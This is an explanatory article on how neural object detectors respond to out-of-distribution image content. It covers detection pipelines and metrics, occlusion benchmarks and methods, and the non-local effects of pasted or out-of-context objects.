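# How object detectors behave on image regions outside their training data

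## What a detector outputs and what counts as outside its training data

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. In a car or a robot, the detector usually runs early in a larger system, and later software uses the boxes to brake, steer or pick fruit. Developers mostly test detectors on images that resemble the training images. These tests do not show what a detector outputs when part of an image is unlike anything in the training images, such as a mattress on the road, mud on the lens, or a bus with a face printed on its side. Researchers have studied these kinds of unfamiliar content one at a time.

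The people who train a detector choose its classes in advance. Everything else in the image is background, which the detector should not report. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector whose classes are "person" and "dog". Trees, fences and frisbees are then all background, and the correct output for a frisbee is no box. A detection is one reported box with its class and score. A false detection, which some papers call a "hallucination", is a detection where no object of that class exists. A miss is an object of a trained class without a correct detection.

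### From pixels to boxes

Suppose a detector receives a photograph of a street, 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, with a parked car and two pedestrians. The detection steps are easiest to follow in Faster R-CNN. Ren, He and colleagues published this design in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), and later work still uses it for comparison.

A convolutional network, called the backbone, first turns the photograph into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a few hundred numbers describing the image around that spot. Each cell corresponds to a square 16 pixels across, so the street photograph becomes a grid of about 60 by 40 cells. The numbers in a cell also depend on pixels well outside its square. The part of the image that can influence a value in the network is called that value's receptive field. Ren and colleagues report receptive fields 171 or 228 pixels across, depending on the backbone,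 for the values that score candidate regions. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high fills less than 8% of a 228-pixel square. The street fills the rest of the square and also affects the scores.

Faster R-CNN then proposes candidate regions, starting from nine template boxes, called anchors, at every grid position. The anchors come in three sizes and three shapes, and there are roughly 20,000 for this photograph. A small network gives each anchor an objectness score, for whether it holds any object, and four numbers that correct its position and size. These corrections are relative to the anchor. The horizontal shift is a fraction of the anchor's width, t_x = (x − x_a)/w_a, and the change in width is the logarithm of the ratio of the new width to the old, t_w = log(w/w_a). For example, if an anchor 128 pixels wide has its centre at x = 400, and the network outputs t_x = 0.25 and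 t_w = −0.69, the box moves 32 pixels to the right and shrinks to half its width. A first round of duplicate removal leaves about 2,000 regions, and usually the few hundred with the highest objectness scores go on to the next stage.

Two more small networks then process those regions. One scores each region for every class, and the other adjusts its box again. The detector discards boxes that score below a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold where accuracy is best on a test set of familiar images, as Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) explain in *FindMeIfYouCan*, so unfamiliar content doesn't affect the choice. Several of the remaining boxes may cover the same pedestrian, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, deletes the duplicates.

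Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which narrows the image down to a short list of regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the short list and predict classes and boxes for a fixed set of positions in a single pass. Examples are YOLO (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, *You Only Look Once*, 2015) and RetinaNet (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, 2017). DETR (Carion, Massa and colleagues, *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, 2020) outputs a fixed number of predictions. Its training matches each real object to exactly one prediction and assigns the remaining predictions to a "no object" class.

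The number of candidates varies widely between designs. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 proposals in Faster R-CNN and 163,206 anchors in RetinaNet, while the original YOLO predicted 98 boxes per image. Designs also differ in their receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a prediction. In YOLO and DETR this is the whole image, because YOLO computed every box from features of the entire image and DETR's attention layers relate every part of the input to every other part.

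The meaning of the score also varies somewhat between detectors. Redmon and colleagues defined the confidence of a YOLO box as the probability that it holds an object times its overlap with the true box, then multiplied that confidence by a class probability to get the score. A YOLO score of 0.6 can therefore reflect doubt about what the object is or where its edges are.

### Overlap, suppression and average precision

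The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is 25 pixels to the right of the other, they share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, so their IoU is 0.6.

Suppose both of those boxes cover the same pedestrian, with scores of 0.9 for box A and 0.7 for box B. Within each class, non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every lower-scoring box that overlaps it by more than a limit (typically 0.5), and repeats with the next remaining box. Here it keeps A and deletes B. If A's score falls below the score threshold, B is no longer suppressed and appears in the output, even if its own score hasn't changed. If A's score falls only to 0.65, B ranks first and suppression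 deletes A. If the classifier relabels A as a cyclist, both boxes remain, because suppression compares only boxes of the same class.

DETR doesn't use non-maximum suppression, but its predictions still depend on one another because its attention layers compare all of them to prevent duplicates. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a detector with two output branches, one that returns at most 300 detections without suppression and one that keeps suppression for slightly higher accuracy.

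Evaluators grade a detector by comparing its boxes with the hand-drawn ones. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps a real object of the same class by at least 0.5 (the usual requirement) and no higher-scoring detection has already been matched to that object. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the score threshold lets more boxes through, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detector errors, defines mAP this way for one fixed overlap requirement; Carion and colleagues report a version that combines several.

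AP rewards a detector for scoring correct boxes above false ones. For example, in a street image with two pedestrians, a detector might output a correct box for each, scored 0.9 and 0.6, and a false box scored 0.8. Precision is 1 when recall reaches ½ and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, so AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83 (some evaluation programs smooth the precision-recall curve first and get slightly different values). If the false box scored 0.95 instead, AP would fall to about 0.58, even though the three boxes are the same.

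Average precision (AP) has two limitations as a measure of how detectors handle content outside their training data. It averages over all confidence thresholds, while a detector in a moving car runs at only one. It also groups all false detections together. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues point out in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that standard tests do not separate a false box on an unknown object from one on random texture.

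### A familiar street with one unfamiliar patch

The training distribution is an idealisation of the process that produced the training images, including the cities, cameras, seasons and times of day they came from and how often each thing appears in them. Papers call data from that distribution in-distribution (ID) and other data out-of-distribution (OOD). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines test data as OOD when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training.

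That definition applies to a collection of images. Images from a town with twice as many cyclists as the training city meet it even if every cyclist looks ordinary. When people call one photograph OOD, they more loosely mean that the training process would hardly ever have produced it.

If a pile of storage crates, 100 by 60 pixels, were on the road in the example photograph, it would cover 1% of the image. Labelling the whole image "in-distribution" would be fair for the other 99% of its pixels but wrong for the crates, which a driver would care about. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) make this argument in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* for networks that assign a class to every pixel. According to *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018), the only public road dataset with OOD images at the time also labelled each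 image as a whole, so it could not be used to test detection of unfamiliar objects in familiar settings.

For detectors, the natural unit to judge as inside or outside the training data is the box. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) defines object-level out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as labeling each detected object by whether its class is one of the trained ones. An object gets no label if the detector does not put a box on it.

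The definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) used in image classification also causes a problem for detectors, which Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes, and anything that is not a digit is OOD. A detector also trains on background, which means everything outside its list of classes. The trained classes and background together cover every possible object, so nothing could be OOD by the classifier's definition. Huang and colleagues resolve this by separating what exists in the world from what the dataset contains. For example, the training data include only the bike racks that the sensor scanned, not every kind that exists. They then sort objects into eight cases by whether the object belongs to a trained class, whether the training data represent it, and whether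 the detector reports it. Their detector works on laser scans, but the scheme does not depend on the sensor.

| Object | Detector reports a box | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained class, represented in training | Correct detection | Miss |
| Trained class, not represented | Cyclist with a dog on his back, correctly detected | Person in a costume, missed |
| Background, represented | Common traffic cone reported as a pedestrian | Common bush, rightly left out |
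| Background, not represented | Uncommon bike rack reported as a person | Rightly left out |

The term "OOD" is ambiguous when applied to individual objects. Huang and colleagues apply it to all background objects, including common ones such as bushes, because they measure only distance from the trained classes. Montoya and colleagues use it for any object whose class is not among the trained classes. Under either usage, a traffic cone outside the trained classes is an OOD object, even if the training images contain a thousand cones and the image around it is ordinary.

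### Changed appearance and unknown objects

A pedestrian in thick fog belongs to a trained class but looks unlike the pedestrians in the training images. This is appearance shift, often called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. A camel on the road is an unknown object, meaning that it belongs to a class the detector was not trained on. Researchers call this semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate, so a scene can have either one or both, as with a camel in fog.

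The distinction matters because the two cases call for opposite outputs. Fog changes the pixels, but the detector should still draw a box around the pedestrian. For an unknown class, it should not make any prediction, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). A detector that lowered all its scores in unfamiliar regions would do better on unknown classes such as camels but worse on pedestrians in fog. The two cases are also not easy to tell apart from the pixels, since a new class nearly always brings a new appearance.

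Unknown objects differ in how much a detector learns about them in training. Ren and colleagues counted an anchor as background if its overlap with every hand-drawn box was below 0.3. The network therefore learns to give litter bins low scores if they appear unmarked in many training images. It learns nothing comparable about camels if none appear in those images. Dhamija and colleagues call objects like the bins "known unknowns" and objects like the camels "unknown unknowns". Detectors represent background in several ways, but no training set can include examples of everything.

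Some content fits neither heading well. Mud on the lens changes how a pedestrian behind it looks, and it is also a visible shape itself. A life-size picture of a pedestrian on a poster looks like a member of a trained class but is not one.

### What can come out

With the crates in the road, or mud over part of the street, the detector can go wrong or right in several ways:

- It reports a false detection, for instance the crates as a car. *TIDE* classes a box that overlaps no object of a trained class as a background error, whether it lies on crates or on bare asphalt.
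- It reports nothing. For the crates this is the output that training aims at, though a car about to hit them gains nothing from it. For a pedestrian behind mud it is a miss.
- It reports a real object with the wrong class or a badly placed box: the pedestrian as a cyclist, say, or only the pedestrian's legs. If the overlap is under 0.5, evaluators book both a false detection and a miss.
- It changes a detection somewhere else, such as the box on the parked car, which neither crates nor mud touch. This is a non-local effect.

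More than one of these can happen in the same image, and similar outputs can have different causes. Miller and colleagues list five causes of a missed detection. There may be no candidate region that covers the object, or the box adjustment may shift a good region off it. The classifier may assign the object to another trained class or score it as background. Finally, suppression may delete a well-placed box and keep a badly placed one that has a higher score.

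Ordinary steps in the detector's pipeline can cause non-local effects in at least two ways. The crates can change the parked car's score if they lie inside the receptive field of the values used to compute it. The detector can also predict a large false "car" box on the crates that overlaps the real car's box and suppresses it. Whether a test can detect such effects depends on how it was built. Huang and colleagues inserted strange objects into recorded scenes and kept only the insertions that didn't affect the detector's predictions for the original objects, so their test set excludes these effects by design.

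## Partly hidden objects

When a parked car hides part of a pedestrian, the detector should still output a box for the pedestrian. It has fewer pixels of the pedestrian to work with, and some of the pixels inside the box show the car. Researchers call this occlusion, and they call the car the occluder.

In 2009 the most widely used test set for pedestrian detectors was INRIA, a collection of photographs in which people mostly appear large and unobstructed. Hardly anyone had measured how well detectors find partly hidden people in real images. *Pedestrian Detection: A Benchmark* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2009) did so using about ten hours of video filmed from a car driving around Los Angeles.

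### Miss rate on the Caltech benchmark

The Caltech Pedestrian Dataset contains 350,000 boxes around about 2,300 people. Annotators drew two boxes for each partly hidden person, one around the visible part and one around the whole body, estimating where the hidden parts were. The hidden share is the fraction of the full box's area that lies outside the visible box. If the full box is 40 by 100 pixels and only the top 40 by 60 are visible, the hidden share is 40%. Dollár and colleagues call a hidden share of 1–35% partial occlusion and 35–80% heavy occlusion. Over 70% of the people were at least partly hidden in at least one frame.

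Miss rate is the share of real pedestrians for whom the detector reports no correct box, or one minus recall. It depends on the score threshold, so it means little without the number of false detections per image. The 2009 benchmark compared seven detectors at one false detection per image. *Pedestrian Detection: An Evaluation of the State of the Art* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2011), a larger journal study, tested sixteen and averaged each detector's miss rate over nine rates of false detections between 0.01 and 1 per image. Most later papers use this average, called the log-average miss rate.

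| Hidden share | Lowest miss rate of seven detectors (one false detection per image) | Lowest log-average miss rate of sixteen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 48% |
| 1–35% | 71% | 73% |
| 35–80% | 93% | 93% |

In both columns, a small amount of cover removed about half of the successful detections, and heavy cover removed nearly all of them. The columns use different measures, so their similarity doesn't mean that detectors had failed to improve.

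These detectors came before the neural networks of the previous section and mostly relied on hand-designed features such as counts of edge directions. Many people expected part-based detectors, which look for pieces of the body separately, to cope better, but the evidence is mixed. The 2009 benchmark seemed to support this expectation, since its one part-based detector lost the least under occlusion. In the journal study, however, a newer version of that detector had its miss rate rise from 61% to 81% under partial occlusion, slightly more than a whole-body detector's rise from 66% to 84%.

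In the journal study, Dollár and colleagues also found that real occlusion mostly follows a few patterns. They divided each full-body box into a grid of 3 by 6 cells, which allows 126 rectangular patterns of visible cells. Seven of those patterns accounted for nearly 97% of the cases. Objects almost always hide people from below or from the side, and the head usually stays visible.

### How a cover lowers the score

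In Faster R-CNN, the classifier receives the features inside a candidate region, resampled to a grid of fixed size (7 by 7 cells in one common version). If a brick wall hides a pedestrian from the waist down, about half of the 49 cells contain features of brick instead of legs, which may count as evidence for background. The cells over the chest change too, because their receptive fields reach down to the wall. The network also computes objectness from this feature map, so the wall may keep the region from reaching the classifier at all.

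The box can also end up in the wrong place. Caltech's evaluation compares detections with a box around the full body, including the hidden part. If a detector draws its box around only the visible 45% of a person, the overlap is at most 0.45, which is too low to count as correct. Detectors can learn to extend the box over the hidden part if the training boxes cover it. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Occlusion for Free* for YOLOv8x, a recent one-stage detector, on the German driving dataset KITTI. The typical box had the correct height at every level of occlusion, but 15% of the boxes on largely hidden pedestrians were more than a tenth too short, compared with 1% on visible ones.

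In a crowd, non-maximum suppression can remove a person whom the classifier recognised. Suppose two people of equal size stand one behind the other, each with a box 41 pixels wide and 100 high. If one box is *d* pixels to the side of the other, their overlap (IoU) is (41 − *d*)/(41 + *d*). With an overlap limit of 0.5, suppression deletes one of the boxes, usually that of the person behind, when *d* is less than about 14 pixels. The front box then covers more than about two thirds of the one behind. Raising the limit would keep both boxes but would also leave more duplicate boxes on people standing alone.

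### Covering half a pedestrian

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, tested whether detectors trained on half a body are better at detecting partly hidden pedestrians. They trained three copies of a small YOLO network on KITTI, one with the normal pedestrian bounding boxes, one with the boxes cut down to the upper half of the body, and one with the boxes cut down to the lower half. A script then covered part of every pedestrian in the test images with either a cardboard box over the upper body, as if the person were carrying it, or a brick wall over the legs, scaled to fit. The table gives average precision for pedestrians, followed by the average confidence score.

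| Test images | Full-body network | Upper-half network | Lower-half network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.874 / 0.844 | 0.852 / 0.803 | 0.845 / 0.801 |
| Cardboard box over upper body | 0.791 / 0.704 | 0.584 / 0.532 | 0.787 / 0.766 |
| Wall over legs | 0.817 / 0.810 | 0.823 / 0.764 | 0.638 / 0.654 |

The cardboard box eliminated the full-body network's detection or cut its confidence by more than 0.5 in 8.3% of images, compared with 1.0% for the wall. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the upper body matters considerably more than the lower body for detecting pedestrians. The Caltech statistics suggest another possible reason. If people in KITTI are also mostly hidden from below, the network was trained on many pedestrians with hidden legs and very few with hidden heads. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the two covers also differ in texture and shape.

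With the cardboard box in place, the network trained on lower halves of bodies gave a higher confidence score than the full-body network in 60% of the test samples, but its average precision was no better (0.787 against 0.791). Scores from separately trained networks may not be on the same scale, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better detector. Henriksson and colleagues propose running the half-body networks only when the main network's confidence is low, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of occlusion, but they didn't test this combined system.

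The lower-half network's precision also fell from 0.845 to 0.787 when the cardboard box covered the upper body, which lies outside the bounding boxes the network was trained to predict. If the pasted cardboard box stayed above the waist, this would be a small non-local effect. The most likely cause is the network's receptive field, which includes the chest even though the network only has to detect the legs.

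### Modelling the object and the cover separately

A standard classifier has no way to treat part of a region as "something in front, ignore it". Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, built a detector that does. It starts from the feature map of an ordinary convolutional network and works as follows:

1. Training groups the feature vectors into a dictionary of typical local patterns, which roughly correspond to parts such as wheels and windows.
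2. For each class and several viewpoints, the model learns how likely each pattern is at each position on the object.
3. A separate occluder model learns which patterns are common in random images that contain none of the classes.
4. On a new image, the model explains each position either as part of the object or as part of an occluder, and multiplies the likelihoods over all positions.

In simplified form, each position contributes the larger of (1 − π) · p(feature | object) and π · p(feature | occluder), where π is the prior probability that something covers that position. Suppose a bush covers four positions on a car, and the leaf features at each have a likelihood of 0.001 under the car model and 0.05 under the occluder model. Ignoring π, the four positions would divide the car's score by 1000⁴, or a trillion, without the occluder model, but only by 20⁴, or 160,000, with it, so the visible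 parts can still decide the outcome. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a longer paper on this family of models, attributes their robustness to roughly locating the occluder and relying on the parts that remain visible.

Wang and colleagues made two further changes for detection. First, visible parts vote for the object's centre and two opposite corners of its box, which replaces the proposal step of Faster R-CNN. Second, the model represents the object and its surroundings separately, with an adjustable weight on the surroundings. Without this separation, a detector with a threshold low enough to find a mostly hidden car may report aeroplanes in empty sky, because aeroplanes often appear against blue sky.

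The main test used images of six kinds of vehicle, with people, animals and plants cut out of other photographs pasted over the vehicle and the area around it. All the detectors in the table were trained on unobstructed vehicles, but the middle one was also trained with CutOut, which blanks out random squares in the training images. Scores are average precision in percent, counting only the highest-scoring box in each image.

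| Vehicle hidden | Surroundings hidden | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN with CutOut | Compositional detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 98.0 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| 20–40% | 0–20% | 88.8 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 40–60% | 0–20% | 72.9 | 76.7 | 82.2 |
| 60–80% | 0–20% | 46.3 | 54.2 | 71.5 |
| 60–80% | 40–60% | 27.0 | 37.5 | 68.2 |

The compositional detector does worse than Faster R-CNN on fully visible vehicles but much better when more than 40% of the vehicle is hidden. The last two rows show that covering more of the surroundings, with the vehicle hidden to the same degree, lowered Faster R-CNN's score by another 19 points and the compositional detector's by 3.

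Other variants show where the improvement comes from. In the hardest condition, replacing Faster R-CNN's classifier with a compositional one raised the score from 27.0 to 46.9. Replacing the proposals with corner voting raised it to 59.8, and giving the surroundings less weight raised it to 68.2. So Faster R-CNN was failing both to propose good regions and to classify them. The test was easy in other respects, though, because the vehicles had a fixed size, images usually contained only one object of a class, and extra false boxes carried no penalty.

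### Ordinary variation or outside the training data

Occlusion makes detection harder by removing information, and it may also create a view unlike those in training. These two effects are easy to confuse. A pedestrian 90% hidden behind a parked car may be a common sight in a driving dataset, but little of the person is left to detect. A pedestrian whose shin is hidden behind a grand piano is an unusual sight, but probably easy to detect because most of the body is visible.

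Which kinds of occlusion are ordinary for a detector depends on its training set. Street video often shows people whose legs are hidden behind a car, but much less often people whose legs are visible and whose head is hidden. A cover that appears in no training image, such as opaque dirt on the lens, is out-of-distribution (OOD) in the stricter sense. Most of the detectors in the Caltech studies were trained on INRIA, which shows mostly unobstructed people, so even common kinds of occlusion were largely new to them. The miss rates of 73% and 93% therefore reflect both the information lost to occlusion and the scarcity of occluded people in the training data.

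Wang and colleagues took images of partly hidden vehicles from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and sorted them by eye into five levels of obstruction. At the heaviest level, Faster R-CNN scored 24.6 after training on unobstructed vehicles, 33.3 after training with blank squares, and 45.6 after training with pasted people, animals and plants, a gain of 21 points over training on unobstructed vehicles. The compositional detector scored 59.6 without any training on obstructed vehicles, so the visible parts still held information that Faster R-CNN wasn't using.

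Pasted occluders make a well-controlled test, since the experimenter knows exactly how much is hidden and can compare the same object with and without the cover. They must also have a lot in common with real occluders, because training on pasted objects helped so much with real occlusion. But pasted covers often have sharp edges and the wrong lighting, and a script can put them where real objects rarely are, so a detector that fails on them might be reacting to signs of pasting rather than to the occlusion.

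Accuracy also depends on what covers the object. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tests two kinds of cover on a model that estimates which way an object is facing, a task related to detection. The model's accuracy was 79.8% on unobstructed objects and 63.0% on a benchmark with 60–80% occlusion. When a single black rectangle covered 70% of the object's box, accuracy was 44.0%. The two tests measure coverage differently, so the comparison is inexact, but a black rectangle probably doesn't affect the model the way a real object such as a bush would.

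Training on simulated occlusion doesn't always improve detection of objects that are partly hidden in real scenes. Onyenweaku and colleagues masked parts of pedestrians while training YOLOv8 detectors. Mean average precision rose by 0.041 on the hard cases in KITTI but didn't improve on CityPersons, another street dataset. Pasted occluders are a reasonable way to compare detectors or to find out how much of an object can be hidden before a detector misses it, but the miss rate measured on them isn't a reliable estimate of the miss rate on a real street.

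### Detectors since 2018

Partial occlusion is now a much smaller problem. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) lists published CityPersons results for ten neural detectors from 2018 to 2022. Their log-average miss rates run from 8% to 13% for people who are 10–35% hidden, and from 33% to 53% for people who are more than 35% hidden. The best detector used to miss nearly all heavily occluded people and now misses about a third, though this comparison is loose because the Caltech figures come from a different dataset.

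More recently, Onyenweaku and colleagues found a similar pattern on KITTI, where YOLOv8x missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of visible ones. They also tried to flag occlusion when the detector does find the person, by comparing two estimates of distance. One comes from the size of the full-body box, because people farther away look smaller. The other comes from a depth network, which tends to give the distance to the nearest surface inside the box. For one partly hidden pedestrian, the box implied 20.8 metres and the depth network 13.6 metres, because the nearest surface was the occluder. A score based on this mismatch separated heavily hidden from visible pedestrians with an AUROC of 0.909, where 0.5 is chance. The score requires no training on occlusion labels, but it can't flag pedestrians the detector missed.

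A detector's confidence may not drop when the object it is searching for is mostly hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) reports tests of detectors that search for whatever object the user names. In simulated scenes, an increasing number of grocery items stood in front of the target item. At least 40 pixels of the target were visible in every scene with three items in front, but in only 12% of scenes with twelve. The average confidence of one detector, Grounding DINO, was 0.40 in both cases. Its boxes had moved to similar items nearby. None of its confident boxes matched the target under heavy occlusion, and only 29% did even when the target was fully visible. The average confidence of another detector, OWLv2, did fall, from 0.12 to 0.04. A box on a different can of soup is a correct detection if any can will do, but it would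 lead a robot that needs a particular can to pick the wrong one.

### Which misses matter most

A log-average miss rate gives every pedestrian in the test equal weight, however far they are from the car. Feifel and colleagues propose sorting errors by their importance for safety. They use pixel-level labels to divide pedestrians into five groups: clearly visible in the foreground, clearly visible in the background, hidden by objects, hidden by other people, and hidden by both. The foreground ends at the distance a car needs to make an emergency stop from 30 km/h. With their values for reaction time, road grip and safety margin, this is 22 metres, where a person is about 190 pixels tall in these images. They also separate false detections near real pedestrians from "ghost detections" unrelated to any pedestrian, which they consider more disruptive to driving.

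The new measure changes which detectors look best. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four network designs. The design with the worst average on the standard measure (11.6%) came second on foreground pedestrians (4.5%), close behind the best design overall (3.8%).

The confidence threshold at which a detector missed the fewest foreground pedestrians varied greatly between training runs of the same design, so developers would have to set it separately for each trained network. Even at a threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors each missed exactly one of the 348 foreground pedestrians.

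The proposal's safety-critical group contains only clearly visible people, which is a serious gap. It leaves out the 932 of 2,549 pedestrians in the three hidden groups, however close they are. A child stepping out from between parked cars ten metres ahead could fall into one of those groups, and the foreground score would not change if the detector missed that child.

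## Objects out of place and unusual backgrounds

A detector can miss a cow in full view on a beach because of the sand and water around it. Researchers call everything around an object in an image its context. An unfamiliar context can be a whole scene, like the beach, or a single strange object elsewhere in an ordinary scene.

Before 2018, many researchers treated context as something detectors lacked. Older detectors slid a window across the image and classified only what was inside it, so researchers added a step that raised the scores of boxes in likely surroundings and lowered the others. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (Barnea and Ben-Shahar, 2017) collected results from 12 papers on adding context. For most classes, most methods gained less than 2 points of average precision (AP), and AP fell for some classes. Neural detectors could already use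 context through their receptive fields, but it was unclear how much they did.

### An elephant in a living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested how one out-of-place object affects detections in the rest of an image. They cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph along its hand-drawn outline and pasted it into a COCO photograph of a living room. They moved the elephant across the room and, at each position, ran a Faster R-CNN detector with a large backbone, whose trained classes included elephants.

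At many positions the detector didn't report the elephant, and at one it reported a chair in the elephant's place. Its output also changed for objects that the elephant did not overlap. It missed a cup and a book that it had found in the original photograph, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also picked images and objects at random, because an elephant in a living room is a contrived case. They pasted each object into an image and moved it in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand test images for a typical pair of image and object. They ran five detectors whose mAP on COCO ranged from 21 to 43. In one photograph, the strongest detector had correctly found hot dogs on a table. When a pasted keyboard partly covered one of them, the detector reported a sandwich and a doughnut there. With the keyboard elsewhere, it reported a couch under the table and a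 teddy bear in place of a hot dog. These examples don't show how common such errors are, because the paper displays images ranked by how many new classes appeared.

### How often other detections change

To measure how common the changes are, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 29 images and steps of 5 pixels. At each position they paired the new detections with those from the unedited image. Only boxes of the same class could form a pair, and they chose the pairing with the largest total overlap (IoU). The matching score is

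S = (sum of the overlaps of all pairs) / max(n_new − 1, n_old),

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of detections before and after pasting. Subtracting 1 keeps a detection of the pasted object itself from lowering the score.

Suppose the detector found four objects in the original image. After pasting, it reports the elephant and three of the four objects in exactly the same places, so the score is 3/max(4 − 1, 4) = 0.75. If it reports the elephant, all four objects and a kite that isn't there, the score is 4/max(6 − 1, 4) = 0.8.

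A position counts as affected if its score is below a threshold τ. The table gives the percentage of affected positions.

| Positions | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All, with pairs of different classes allowed | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any detected box | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
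| Pasted object covers no detected box | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9.0 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object altered the other detections at 20.6% of positions. The figure falls to 4.5% where the object covered no detected box, so most of the large changes probably involve ordinary occlusion, while the 4.5% are non-local effects. The threshold is lenient, since in the example with four objects the detector could lose two of them, score exactly 0.5 and not count as affected. At the strictest threshold, 22.4% of the positions without overlap were affected, but more than half of those scored at least 0.95, which usually means boxes had shifted slightly.

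These percentages are rough. Neighbouring positions in one image give similar results, so the effective sample size is closer to 29 than to the many thousands of positions tested. The paper doesn't name the detector behind the table. Its text describes τ as a limit on the score of the whole image, but the table's caption describes it as the minimum overlap for a pair of boxes.

### How a distant object can change a detection

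Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is feature interference, where features from one part of the image mix into the score of an object in another part. This can happen inside the box, because the box is a rectangle and the object usually isn't, so the detector pools background pixels along with the object. It can also happen from outside, through the receptive fields of the pooled features. They illustrated both with a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 had labelled "zebra":

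1. They blacked out everything outside the box. The label stayed "zebra".
2. They also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat. The label changed to "cat".
3. They kept only the cat inside the box and filled the area outside it with random noise. The label changed to "dog".

The second step shows that pixels inside the box, but not on the cat, were keeping the label wrong. The third step shows that pixels outside the box can change the label too. The test used only one cat, though, and an image full of random noise is itself far from the training data.

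Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, tested the effect of receptive fields by comparing three small networks on 6,000 simple images. The networks classified the garment in the top-left quarter of each image as a pullover or a shirt. The first network received only that quarter. The second processed the whole image and then cropped the feature map, as Faster R-CNN does. The third used the whole feature map, as YOLO does. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

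| Other three quarters | Crops the image | Crops the feature map | No cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random clothing | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Same companions for each class in training and test | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Companions swapped between the classes in the test | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

In the third row, pullovers always appeared with a dress, a coat and a bag, and shirts with trousers, a sandal and an ankle boot. When the test swapped these surrounding items, the two networks with access to context misclassified nearly every image. They had learned to classify the surrounding items and ignore the object, and cropping the feature map didn't prevent this. Context in real photographs rarely predicts an object's class so reliably, so the effect there should be much weaker.

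Because detectors depend on context, a printed patch can suppress the detection of an object it doesn't touch. An attacker computes the patch's pattern to mislead the detector, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues used ordinary objects and varied only their position. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) cites related work by Saha and colleagues (2020), who suppressed detections by changing only the background.

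Non-maximum suppression can also cause a change in one box's score to affect whether another box is kept. Suppose three candidate boxes for chairs are each 100 pixels wide and equally high, and each starts 30 pixels to the right of the previous one. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.54, above the usual limit of 0.5, and the outer two have an IoU of 0.25. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55 from left to right, suppression keeps the left and right boxes and deletes the middle one. If a pasted object then covers the first 30 pixels of the left box and that box's score drops below the detection threshold, suppression keeps the middle box and deletes the right one, even though the pasted object doesn't overlap the right box.

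This chain reaction probably explains only some of the non-local effects. Something has to change the first score, and if the pasted object covers no detected box, that change would usually have to come through the receptive field. Each link in the chain also spreads the effect by less than a third of a box's width when the boxes are the same size. DETR-type detectors don't use non-maximum suppression, so any non-local effects in them must have another cause.

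Detectors may also learn which objects appear together. If no training photograph shows an elephant with books, an elephant might make the detector less likely to report books. To avoid such unfamiliar pairs, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to another place in the same photograph, which adds no new class. In four randomly chosen photographs, the detector again reported objects that weren't there, so unfamiliar pairs of classes can't be the whole explanation.

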